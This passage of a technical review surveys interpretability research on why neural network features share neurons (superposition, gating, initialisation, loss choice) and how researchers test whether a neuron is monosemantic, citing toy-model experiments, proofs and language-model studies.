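When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a bias, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. With enough features, a network without a bias approximated one by averaging over many features. They concluded that the model uses its hidden ReLU only when the task requires it, and chose a task that does.

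### Absolute values

The task was to output the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. Since

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

a feature needs two neurons if it shares with no other, one for each sign. A network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned exactly this arrangement.

The networks described earlier, with 100 features and 40 neurons, could represent only 20 features without sharing neurons. Importance fell by 20% from each feature to the next, so the 21st feature was about 1% as important as the first. When features were common, each neuron again represented a single feature. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons still represented a single feature, usually one of the most important, while others became highly polysemantic. All features within a network were equally frequent, so frequency cannot explain why only some got their own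 neurons. This pattern looks like the allocation of capacity among dimensions, except that here the dimensions are neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also traced how one network with only a little sharing computed its outputs, and found an arrangement they call asymmetric superposition. It addresses a problem that arises when a neuron treats features A and B equally. Such a neuron receives $x_A - x_B$ and adds its activation to both outputs. If only A is active, at 1, A's output correctly rises by 1, but B's output also rises by 1 when it should stay at 0. If only B is active, at −1, the same error occurs in A's output.

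The asymmetric neuron receives $2x_A - \tfrac12 x_B$. It adds half of its activation to A's output and twice its activation to B's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output and an unwanted 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and an unwanted ¼ to A's. Compared with the symmetric neuron, the interference is a quarter as large in A's output and four times as large in B's.

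A second neuron corrects for the interference on B. It fires when A is positive and pushes B's output below zero. The ReLU on the output then turns this into 0, which is correct whenever B is absent. B's value is lost only when B occurs together with a positive A, which is unusual if both are rare. Elhage and colleagues found two such pairs of neurons in the network. A few small weights remained, which they believe act as conditional biases.

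The asymmetric neuron responds four times as strongly to A as to an equally strong B, which makes A its primary feature.

### Clusters with their own rules

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) studies a task in which the relevant feature depends on the input. Each input is a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. In cluster $c$, number $c$ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The next 25 are random, and the target in cluster $c$ is a nonlinear function of one of them, number $25+c$. The last 10 never affect the target. The network therefore has to use each of the 25 random numbers in one cluster and ignore it in the other 24. It had 4,096 hidden neurons and received no cluster labels.

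Abedsoltan and colleagues gave each neuron two scores. The specialisation score is the length of the part of a neuron's weight vector along one cluster's two relevant coordinates, divided by the vector's whole length. They counted a neuron as specialised if it scored at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score is the share of a neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that fired equally on all clusters would score 0.04.

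They compared ReLU and GELU with two gated activation functions, SwiGLU (the gated neuron described earlier, with Swish) and ReGLU (the same with ReLU in place of Swish). The first column counts the neurons that make up 99.9% of the network's total weight-based importance:

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, as share of active | Mean monosemanticity score of specialised neurons | Specialised neurons with over half their activation from one cluster |
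|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 72% |

With the directions of the weights randomised, practically no neurons passed the specialisation test. The clusters were equally common, so frequency does not explain the specialisation. But the network had over 160 neurons per cluster, so this experiment shows neurons specialising when there is no shortage of them.

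GELU had the highest share of specialised neurons and the lowest monosemanticity score. This is possible because specialisation depends only on the direction of the weights, while firing also depends on the threshold. Take a ReLU neuron with weights of 0.71 on each of cluster $c$'s two coordinates and no bias. Its specialisation score is 1, the maximum. But coordinate $25+c$ also varies in the other 24 clusters, where it means nothing, and it switches the neuron on about half the time. Only about 14% of the neuron's squared activation comes from its own cluster. If we change the weights to 0.95 on the coordinate that identifies the cluster and 0.32 on the other, and add a bias of −0.63, the specialisation score is still 1, but the share of squared activation from the neuron's own cluster rises to about 90%.

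A gated neuron can divide this work, with one weight vector detecting the cluster and the other reading the relevant number. ReLU also outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, whereas Swish and GELU can output small negative values, which may be why ReGLU neurons fired more exclusively than SwiGLU ones. Two further experiments, with 50 clusters whose relevant directions overlapped, fit this explanation. Specialised ReLU and ReGLU neurons had mean monosemanticity scores of at least 0.97, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 for GELU and SwiGLU.

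Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that neurons specialise in a simplified version of the task, with a cubic target and very small initial weights. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron turns towards a direction that correlates with the target, and the only stable directions belong to single clusters. The neuron's random starting direction determines which cluster it aligns with. With 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to give at least a 99% chance that every cluster has a neuron. The theorem covers the direction of the weights, not whether each neuron fires for only one cluster.

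A second theorem compares how much data two kinds of method need as the number of clusters $K$ grows. A two-layer ReLU network of limited weight size can reach vanishing error with a number of examples that grows like $K^7$. Kernel methods that use one set of directions for all inputs keep a nonzero error for any sample size that grows as a fixed power of $K$, even when given the best such set in advance. The proof assumes that the input reveals its cluster without noise and that training finds the network with the lowest error on the examples. It constructs a specialised network to show that a good solution exists, but it does not show that training must find a specialised solution or that a network with shared neurons would need more data.

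### Targets that need no gate

If neurons specialise because of the nonlinearity, they should be less likely to do so when the target is linear. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) give some evidence for this in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. Their simplified training equations leave out individual neurons, so they looked for targets on which real 8,000-neuron networks behaved differently from what the equations predict.

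The neurons specialised little when the target was a single input coordinate, $z_1$. The gradient did not amplify any direction more than the others, and all the neurons developed at a similar pace. When the target was a sum of squares, $(z_1^2-1)+(z_2^2-1)$, about 500 neurons came to respond orders of magnitude more strongly than the rest.

Neurons specialised only mildly on a third target, $z_1 + z_1z_2$, even though it contains a product, which no linear network can compute. One reason may be that the neurons respond to sums and differences, as in Chan's multiplication example. Turnbull and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied, but not which features caused the variation. Their results therefore support a link between nonlinear targets and specialised neurons, but do not show that the specialised neurons were monosemantic.

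### Many gates on few neurons

The main objection to the nonlinear-gate explanation is that with more neurons than the two in the rectification example at the start of this section, a later layer can combine several mixed activations, which lets many functions share the same gates. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ on/off inputs when only a few inputs are on at once. The direct solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To read off the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons that connect to both.

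Suppose 10,000 neurons each connect to any given input with a probability of 10%. Each pair of inputs then has about 100 neurons in common, and each neuron is shared by about 5,000 pairs. If inputs 1 and 2 are both on, all of their common neurons fire and their average activation is 1. If input 1 is on with an unrelated input instead, only about a tenth of those neurons also connect to the unrelated input and fire, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. The answers are still usable even though every neuron is highly polysemantic.

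Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$. When the inputs overlap, it grows roughly as $\sqrt m$. Both results describe very large $m$. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound contains a factor of $\log^8 m$, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With an allowed error of 0.1, and leaving aside constant factors, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. The theorem therefore shows that sharing takes fewer neurons once $m$ is large enough, but not that it does so at the size of a real layer.

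*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this kind of sharing has limits. A network whose parameters can be set to compute any list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that does this without errors using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. The construction requires that only a few inputs are on at once, and the lower bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter.

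A layer of $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ such features, although it could store exponentially many. Gating does limit sharing, as the nonlinear-gate explanation implies, but the limit for 1,000 neurons is still on the order of 100,000 features. So a feature that needs a gate doesn't necessarily need its own neuron.

### Do trained networks share their gates?

These constructions show what weights could do, and training might not find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time. The networks learned to share, but not in the way that Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Every neuron read every input, with a weight that took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, this sorts the neurons into four groups: A, where both inputs have the positive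 weight; C, where both have the negative weight; and B1 and B2, where the signs differ. With a small positive bias, the combination

$$4\,(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$$

of the groups' average activations is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, apart from noise from the other inputs.

The networks used this dense arrangement even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every pair of inputs its own neuron. Newgas had weighted the training examples so that the rare cases with both inputs on counted as much as the others, and a large trainable readout did much of the computation. When ten or more inputs were on at once, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, especially when they had few neurons.

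A second line of experiments led to a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed the ReLU of 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues themselves suspected that the network's solution might depend less on the features being rarely active than computation in superposition should.

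Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network passed its features through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. This is equivalent to training on

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes features into one another's targets. When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they took a network trained with $M$ and continued its training without it.

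Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, confirmed that a network trained on the clean task with the usual squared error computes half the features and ignores the other half. They changed only the loss, from the second power of the error to the fourth, and the new network computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output was the second feature in every case tested. Every power above 2 that they tested, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

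The fourth-power loss favours sharing because it penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. A single error of 1 adds 1 to either the squared or the fourth-power loss. Ten errors of 0.3 add 0.9 to the squared loss but only 0.08 to the fourth-power loss.

This doesn't explain why the absolute-value networks shared neurons under the ordinary squared loss. One possible explanation is that those networks had a bias and a ReLU on their outputs, which can remove small or negative interference. The 50-neuron network had neither, so all the interference reached its outputs. Whether features that need a gate get their own neurons may therefore depend on how the network processes the neurons' outputs and how the loss treats small errors. Language models train on the log-probability of the next token instead of either of these losses.

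Features in the fourth-power network lined up with the neuron axes, in that each used a few neurons strongly and the rest hardly at all, though no neuron was dedicated to a single feature. The gate explains why features do not sit at arbitrary angles to the axes, but something else has to discourage sharing before a feature gets its own neuron.

The evidence for language models is indirect. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read all the pairwise ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, so being able to read a computed feature from a layer is not enough evidence. Better evidence would be signs that a model cleans up the errors that shared computation creates, as their deep constructions must do between steps. They mention one such sign in GPT-2, whose outputs barely change when one slightly disturbs its activations, but call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*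 (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which disturbing the activations of large language models gave evidence of error correction for specific features.

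## Why do features share neurons even when there are enough neurons?

In the compression models, features share neurons because there are more features than dimensions. But the networks that Newgas trained on pairwise ANDs shared neurons even when every pair of inputs could have had its own neuron, so scarcity can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is chance at the start of training.

### Collisions between features

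Training begins with random weights, so each feature starts out more strongly connected to some neurons than to others. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that two unrelated features can start with the same strongest neuron and both stay on it, even when other neurons are free. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

Their model, which the blog post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes in detail, has $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$. It resembles the ReLU output model, but it has no biases and only one feature is active in each training example. The loss also includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the total size of each feature's weights:

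$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\sum_k |W_{ik}|\Big].$$

Leaving interference aside, and ignoring a constant factor, training changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

$$(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}|-\lambda.$$

The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.04 and a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.55 on two neurons, the threshold is about 0.70, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks. The threshold rises as the small weights disappear, until only one weight is left. Lecomte confirmed in a reply to a reader that the penalty was strong enough to align the features completely with the neurons.

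If two features come to share a neuron with the same sign, each activates the other's output, and this interference pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If their signs are opposite, the output ReLU prevents any error, so both can stay on the neuron.

The expected number of such collisions follows from the same argument as the birthday problem. Among 23 people, a shared birthday is about as likely as not, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Here, any two features have the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

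$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

With 256 features and 256 neurons, this formula gives about 64 shared neurons. With 4,096 neurons, sixteen for every feature, it still gives four. Experiments across this range of widths matched the formula. Reducing the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons, and in general the width has to grow with the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues also find that noise in the neurons, like the penalty, can lead to incidental polysemanticity.

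One reader of the post objected that the result depends on training data in which two features are never active together, and predicted that sharing would mostly disappear if features were active independently. The authors replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

We can also expect some sharing to survive. Suppose two features occasionally occur together, so separate neurons would give a lower loss, and one feature acquires a tiny weight $\varepsilon$ on an unused neuron. The penalty rises in proportion to the size of $\varepsilon$, but the reconstruction error changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, because positive and negative values of $\varepsilon$ have the same effect. Every sufficiently small step towards the unused neuron therefore raises the loss.

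A more serious limitation is that the hidden neurons in this model have no activation function and can go negative. An ordinary ReLU neuron can't store two features as opposites, although a gated neuron could. The post suggests that features from different contexts might also share a neuron harmlessly, if the rest of the network can use the context to distinguish them.

The post also proposes, but does not test, duplicating a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Ideally, each copy would end up with one of the two features.

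### The same loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that how training proceeds also matters in a layer with a ReLU. Their main task uses 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so about eight are active at once. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, from which a network with 1,024 neurons has to recover all 512 features. The hidden layer therefore has two neurons per feature, even though the input has too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

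Jermyn and colleagues presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for over 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

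The number of monosemantic neurons changed little once the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues therefore weakly believe that these solutions are separate minima with no path of equal loss between them. Which minimum a network reaches depends on the path training takes.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep them silent when other features produce a weak false signal, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. To test whether the bias could steer training, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. No neuron fired at first, so there was no gradient. They added a decay term that slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

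A likely reason is that a neuron with a high threshold at first fires only on the inputs that best match its random weights, so it learns from few features at a time. Starting biases closer to zero than about $-\sqrt{p}$ (−0.125 here) did not work well. In magnitude, this limit is roughly the size of a neuron's typical input at the start.

A penalty on activations also made these networks more monosemantic, although a similar penalty keeps features sharing neurons in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. Both penalties encourage each feature to use few neurons. The results may differ because the hidden ReLU prevents features from sharing a neuron by using opposite signs.

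Even the cleanest networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 input dimensions had 33, 65 and 130 of them, respectively. Together, these neurons passed on a weak, nearly linear copy of the input. This copy slightly raises each feature's output in proportion to its apparent strength, which lowers the error because a weak signal might be real. The adjustment is almost the same for every feature, so giving each its own neuron would help little.

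The extra monosemantic neurons weren't redundant either. When a feature had one neuron, its output stayed near zero until the feature's strength reached about 0.4, then rose in a straight line. A second neuron allowed another bend, which made the output more accurate for strong values.

When the networks had to output absolute values, though, the more monosemantic ones had lower losses. Reliably producing these networks required a negative starting bias and either a higher learning rate or a slower decay of the bias.

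### More neurons and rarer features

Jermyn and colleagues kept the number of features at 512 and varied the number of neurons. The number of monosemantic neurons grew as the layer widened, even after neurons outnumbered features and the loss had almost stopped improving. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at 512 neurons, one per feature, though longer training might have raised it in the widest layers.

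They also compared networks whose biases started negative with networks whose biases started near zero. The losses were indistinguishable with 16 to 128 neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. Scarcity therefore still matters in this task, because it determines whether separating the features increases the loss. But a network with plenty of neurons may still mix features, depending on its initial biases.

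Wider layers need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better with the same amount of computation. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports more success on Boolean tasks, where adding neurons without adding parameters reduced the overlap between features. Its main measure is the capacity defined by Scherlis and colleagues, which does not show whether features line up with single neurons.

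Jermyn and colleagues found that rarer features had more monosemantic neurons. In the compression models, rarity instead increases sharing, because dimensions are scarce and rarity reduces the loss from sharing them. In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, neurons are plentiful, and the difficulty is recognising a feature in a compressed input.

If a neuron reads along one feature's direction, the other features add noise with a standard deviation of roughly

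$$\sqrt{\frac{Np}{3D}},$$

where $Np$ is the average number of active features and $D$ is the number of input dimensions. With eight active features and 64 dimensions, the noise is about 0.2, while the feature's own strength can be anything up to 1. A threshold of 0.4 removes most of the noise and keeps the stronger signals. With 128 active features, the noise is about 0.8, and no threshold separates the two well. Accordingly, almost no monosemantic neurons remained by that point.

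The number of monosemantic neurons peaked when features were active on about 3% of inputs and fell when they were rarer. The fall came from the training schedule, because the rarer features appeared so seldom that the negative biases had mostly decayed before the networks could learn them. A slower decay restored many of the monosemantic neurons. When feature frequencies followed a power law, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss levelled off, probably because the rarest features were still getting their own neurons. A rare feature may therefore lack its own neuron because training stopped too early.

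### Does the language-model loss favour mixing?

All these toy models minimise squared error. Language models minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this loss can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons.

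Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present in each input, and each one determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

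The table adds the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and a case where A is present half the time:

| Frequency of A | Frequency of B, C and D | Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 each | A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 each | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 each | A | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 each | A and B | 0.61 | 0.42 |

When the features are equally common, a dedicated neuron and a shared one give the same squared error, as Bricken and colleagues say they may. Cross-entropy is lowest for the neuron that carries the most information about the next token, which is the one that fires closest to half the time. The neuron should therefore respond only to A if A is present on more than 40% of inputs, and otherwise be shared. Few features of language are that common, so if there were only one neuron, it would usually do better by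 responding to many of them.

But this example has too few neurons, since one neuron has to represent four features. With three neurons, A, B and C can have one each, and D is present whenever all three are inactive. The loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero, and sharing neurons can't improve on that. The argument shows that polysemantic neurons don't require superposition, but not that cross-entropy favours them when there are enough neurons. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture cannot make language models fully monosemantic. That follows only if language has more useful features than any practical layer has neurons, which seems likely.

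### How much is luck?

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace how small initial differences decide what a neuron will represent. They trained 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron's weights started as a random mixture of waves with 11 possible frequencies and ended up as a wave with just one. He and colleagues prove, for neurons that square their inputs and start with small weights, that the frequency that starts out large and with its input and output waves well aligned grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron.

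With more than 40 neurons per frequency, every frequency came to dominate at least one neuron. In a narrower layer, a feature is more likely to end up without a neuron by chance. If 25 neurons each settled on one of 25 clusters at random, as in the early-training theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues, an average of nine clusters would get no neuron. Later training might correct this.

A network's initial weights also seem to matter when each feature uses several neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found that small networks trained on Boolean formulas compute features on overlapping sets of neurons. If ten features use four neurons each, they have to share neurons in a layer of 20, even though the layer has two neurons per feature. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery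 Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied which parts of such networks can learn the task alone when reset to their initial weights. The successful parts began close to the sets of neurons that the features ended up using.

If the starting weights matter this much, networks trained from different random seeds should divide the same features among their neurons differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested this with pairs of toy models that had 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Many features appeared in both models of a pair, but almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of 0.5 or more. The result shows that arrangements vary, but because these models had fewer neurons than features, it doesn't show that features share neurons even when there are enough.

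Retraining a language model can also test whether luck decides which features get dedicated neurons. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of getting one in each training run, independent of other runs. Then only about 5% of the features with a dedicated neuron in one run should have one in the next. If the proportion is much higher, something about those features, or about how the model uses them, must make a dedicated neuron more likely.

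## How is a clean neuron recognised, and which features were found in one first?

Retraining can show which features regularly get their own neurons only if researchers can tell when a neuron is clean. An early example shows why this is hard. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 hidden units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews in a standard test, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

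They suggested two possible reasons. Sentiment helps predict the text of a review, and an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage features to line up with units. These are early versions of the importance and nonlinear-gate explanations.

Radford and colleagues also concluded that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the unit and training a classifier on the others. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of shorter reviews, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The unit was a good detector of sentiment, but other units also carried information about it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later found that a single direction, which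 can span many neurons, captures most of the information about sentiment in a range of models.

### What the strongest activations hide

The most common test of a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for a shared theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model, on sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels.

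The Quora questions that most strongly activated coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer were about the meaning of particular songs. The top question-answering passages began with dates. In the top sentences from novels, characters took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the coordinate, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

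Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten top sentences for single coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the collection changes the pattern.

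These coordinates belong to BERT's final hidden state, where no elementwise activation function acts on them, so we had little reason to expect them to be clean. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about how mixed MLP neurons are. But it shows that a theme among the top examples is weak evidence of a clean neuron, since almost any direction has one.

MLP neurons can produce the same illusion. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

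One response is to look for several meanings from the start. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use language models to do this in four steps:

1. One model reads a neuron's top examples and drafts a broad description that keeps every plausible cue.
2. A second model breaks the description into single conditions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings.
4. Another model rewrites the description of each group several times, using feedback on how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

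The method found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend on how finely the method divides meanings, so a neuron for cutlery might count as having three. The method starts from high activations only, so it can miss what a neuron does at lower levels. In gated models such as Llama and Gemma, it can also miss a separate meaning for negative activations.

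To split a neuron in a vision model, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups the neuron's top activations by which units in the previous layer produced them, then divides its input weights among several subunits that add up exactly to the original. This avoids relying on a written description, but it too starts from the strongest activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the whole range of activation, which reveals the weaker responses, and found that neurons look less clean than they do from their top examples alone. A random sample can still miss a rare second meaning. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has only about a 10% chance of including it.

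### Firing on every case and no others

A stricter test checks both whether the neuron fires whenever the feature is present and whether it fires only then. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why both matter with the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. A description of the neuron can be scored by dividing the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

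| Description | Share of the neuron's firings that fit | Share of fitting images that activate it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The images that activate a "pet" neuron also fit the label "animal", so looking only at those images cannot show that "animal" is too broad. Checking only whether the neuron fires on each image that fits a label cannot rule out "dog", which is too narrow, because the neuron fires on dogs too. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including correlation, the overlap in the table, and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two shares. Judging only the strongest activations failed, as did mixing the strongest with a few random examples.

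Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) applied the two-way test to the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 neurons mentioned earlier. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-scoring explanations. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of its firings were on phrases that fitted. For example, a neuron supposedly for days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but missed "Thursday" in one sentence, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

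The original scores were high because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", the five random ones have about a 5% chance of exposing the mistake. Huang and colleagues also copied a neuron's activation from one prompt into another to see whether the model's answer changed accordingly, and found little or no effect.

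The two-way test also has a weakness, because its result depends on how common the feature is in the test data. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of French tokens and 1% of all others. If half the test tokens are French, its F1 score is 0.97. If only one in a thousand is French, most of its firings come from other languages and the score drops to 0.16. Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that scored over 0.95 as a detector of paper titles. In the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section headings.

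A clean neuron can also look mixed if a researcher tests it for the wrong feature. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares the overlap in neuron activity between different senses of the same word with the overlap between different words that share a sense. A neuron that tracks the form of a word would respond to both senses of "bank", and a researcher who labels only meanings might wrongly call it polysemantic.

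### One neuron or many?

Gurnee and colleagues searched systematically for clean neurons in seven Pythia models, an open family of language models trained on the same text. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and about 12,000 to 524,000 neurons. The search covered over 100 features in ten collections, including languages, programming languages, grammar, two-word phrases and facts about people.

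A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a feature is present from the activations of at most $k$ neurons. If one neuron does as well as many, the feature may have a neuron to itself. One study varied $k$ from 1 to 256. Averaged over models and features, and using the best layer for each, probes reached an F1 score of about 0.83 with one well-chosen neuron and about 0.90 with eight. With randomly chosen neurons, they reached 0.57 with one and 0.76 with eight.

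Most of the improvement over a random neuron thus came from a single neuron, but this does not mean that most features have dedicated neurons. A one-neuron probe only has to separate the feature from the other examples in its dataset, and the neuron may also respond to many other things. Needing several neurons to detect a feature does not prove that those neurons are polysemantic, either. A probe for living female footballers might combine three clean neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for football.

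### Phrases in early layers, contexts in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of either word alone. For each phrase, they looked for neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not when only one of its words was present. They found many that distinguished these cases almost perfectly, but on a wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

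Several neurons that each respond to many phrases can together identify one phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in an early layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from almost everything else. This works because the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron responded to a random 1,000 out of a million phrases, we would expect only 0.001 unrelated phrases to activate all three.

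The neurons also detected phrases better than random directions in the same layers did, so the phrases were not spread at arbitrary angles to the neurons. Each feature used a few neurons but shared all of them with other features, as in the fourth-power network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. Early layers also had unusually large input weights and negative biases. This fits a construction for packing many mutually exclusive features into little space, though Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it could have other causes.

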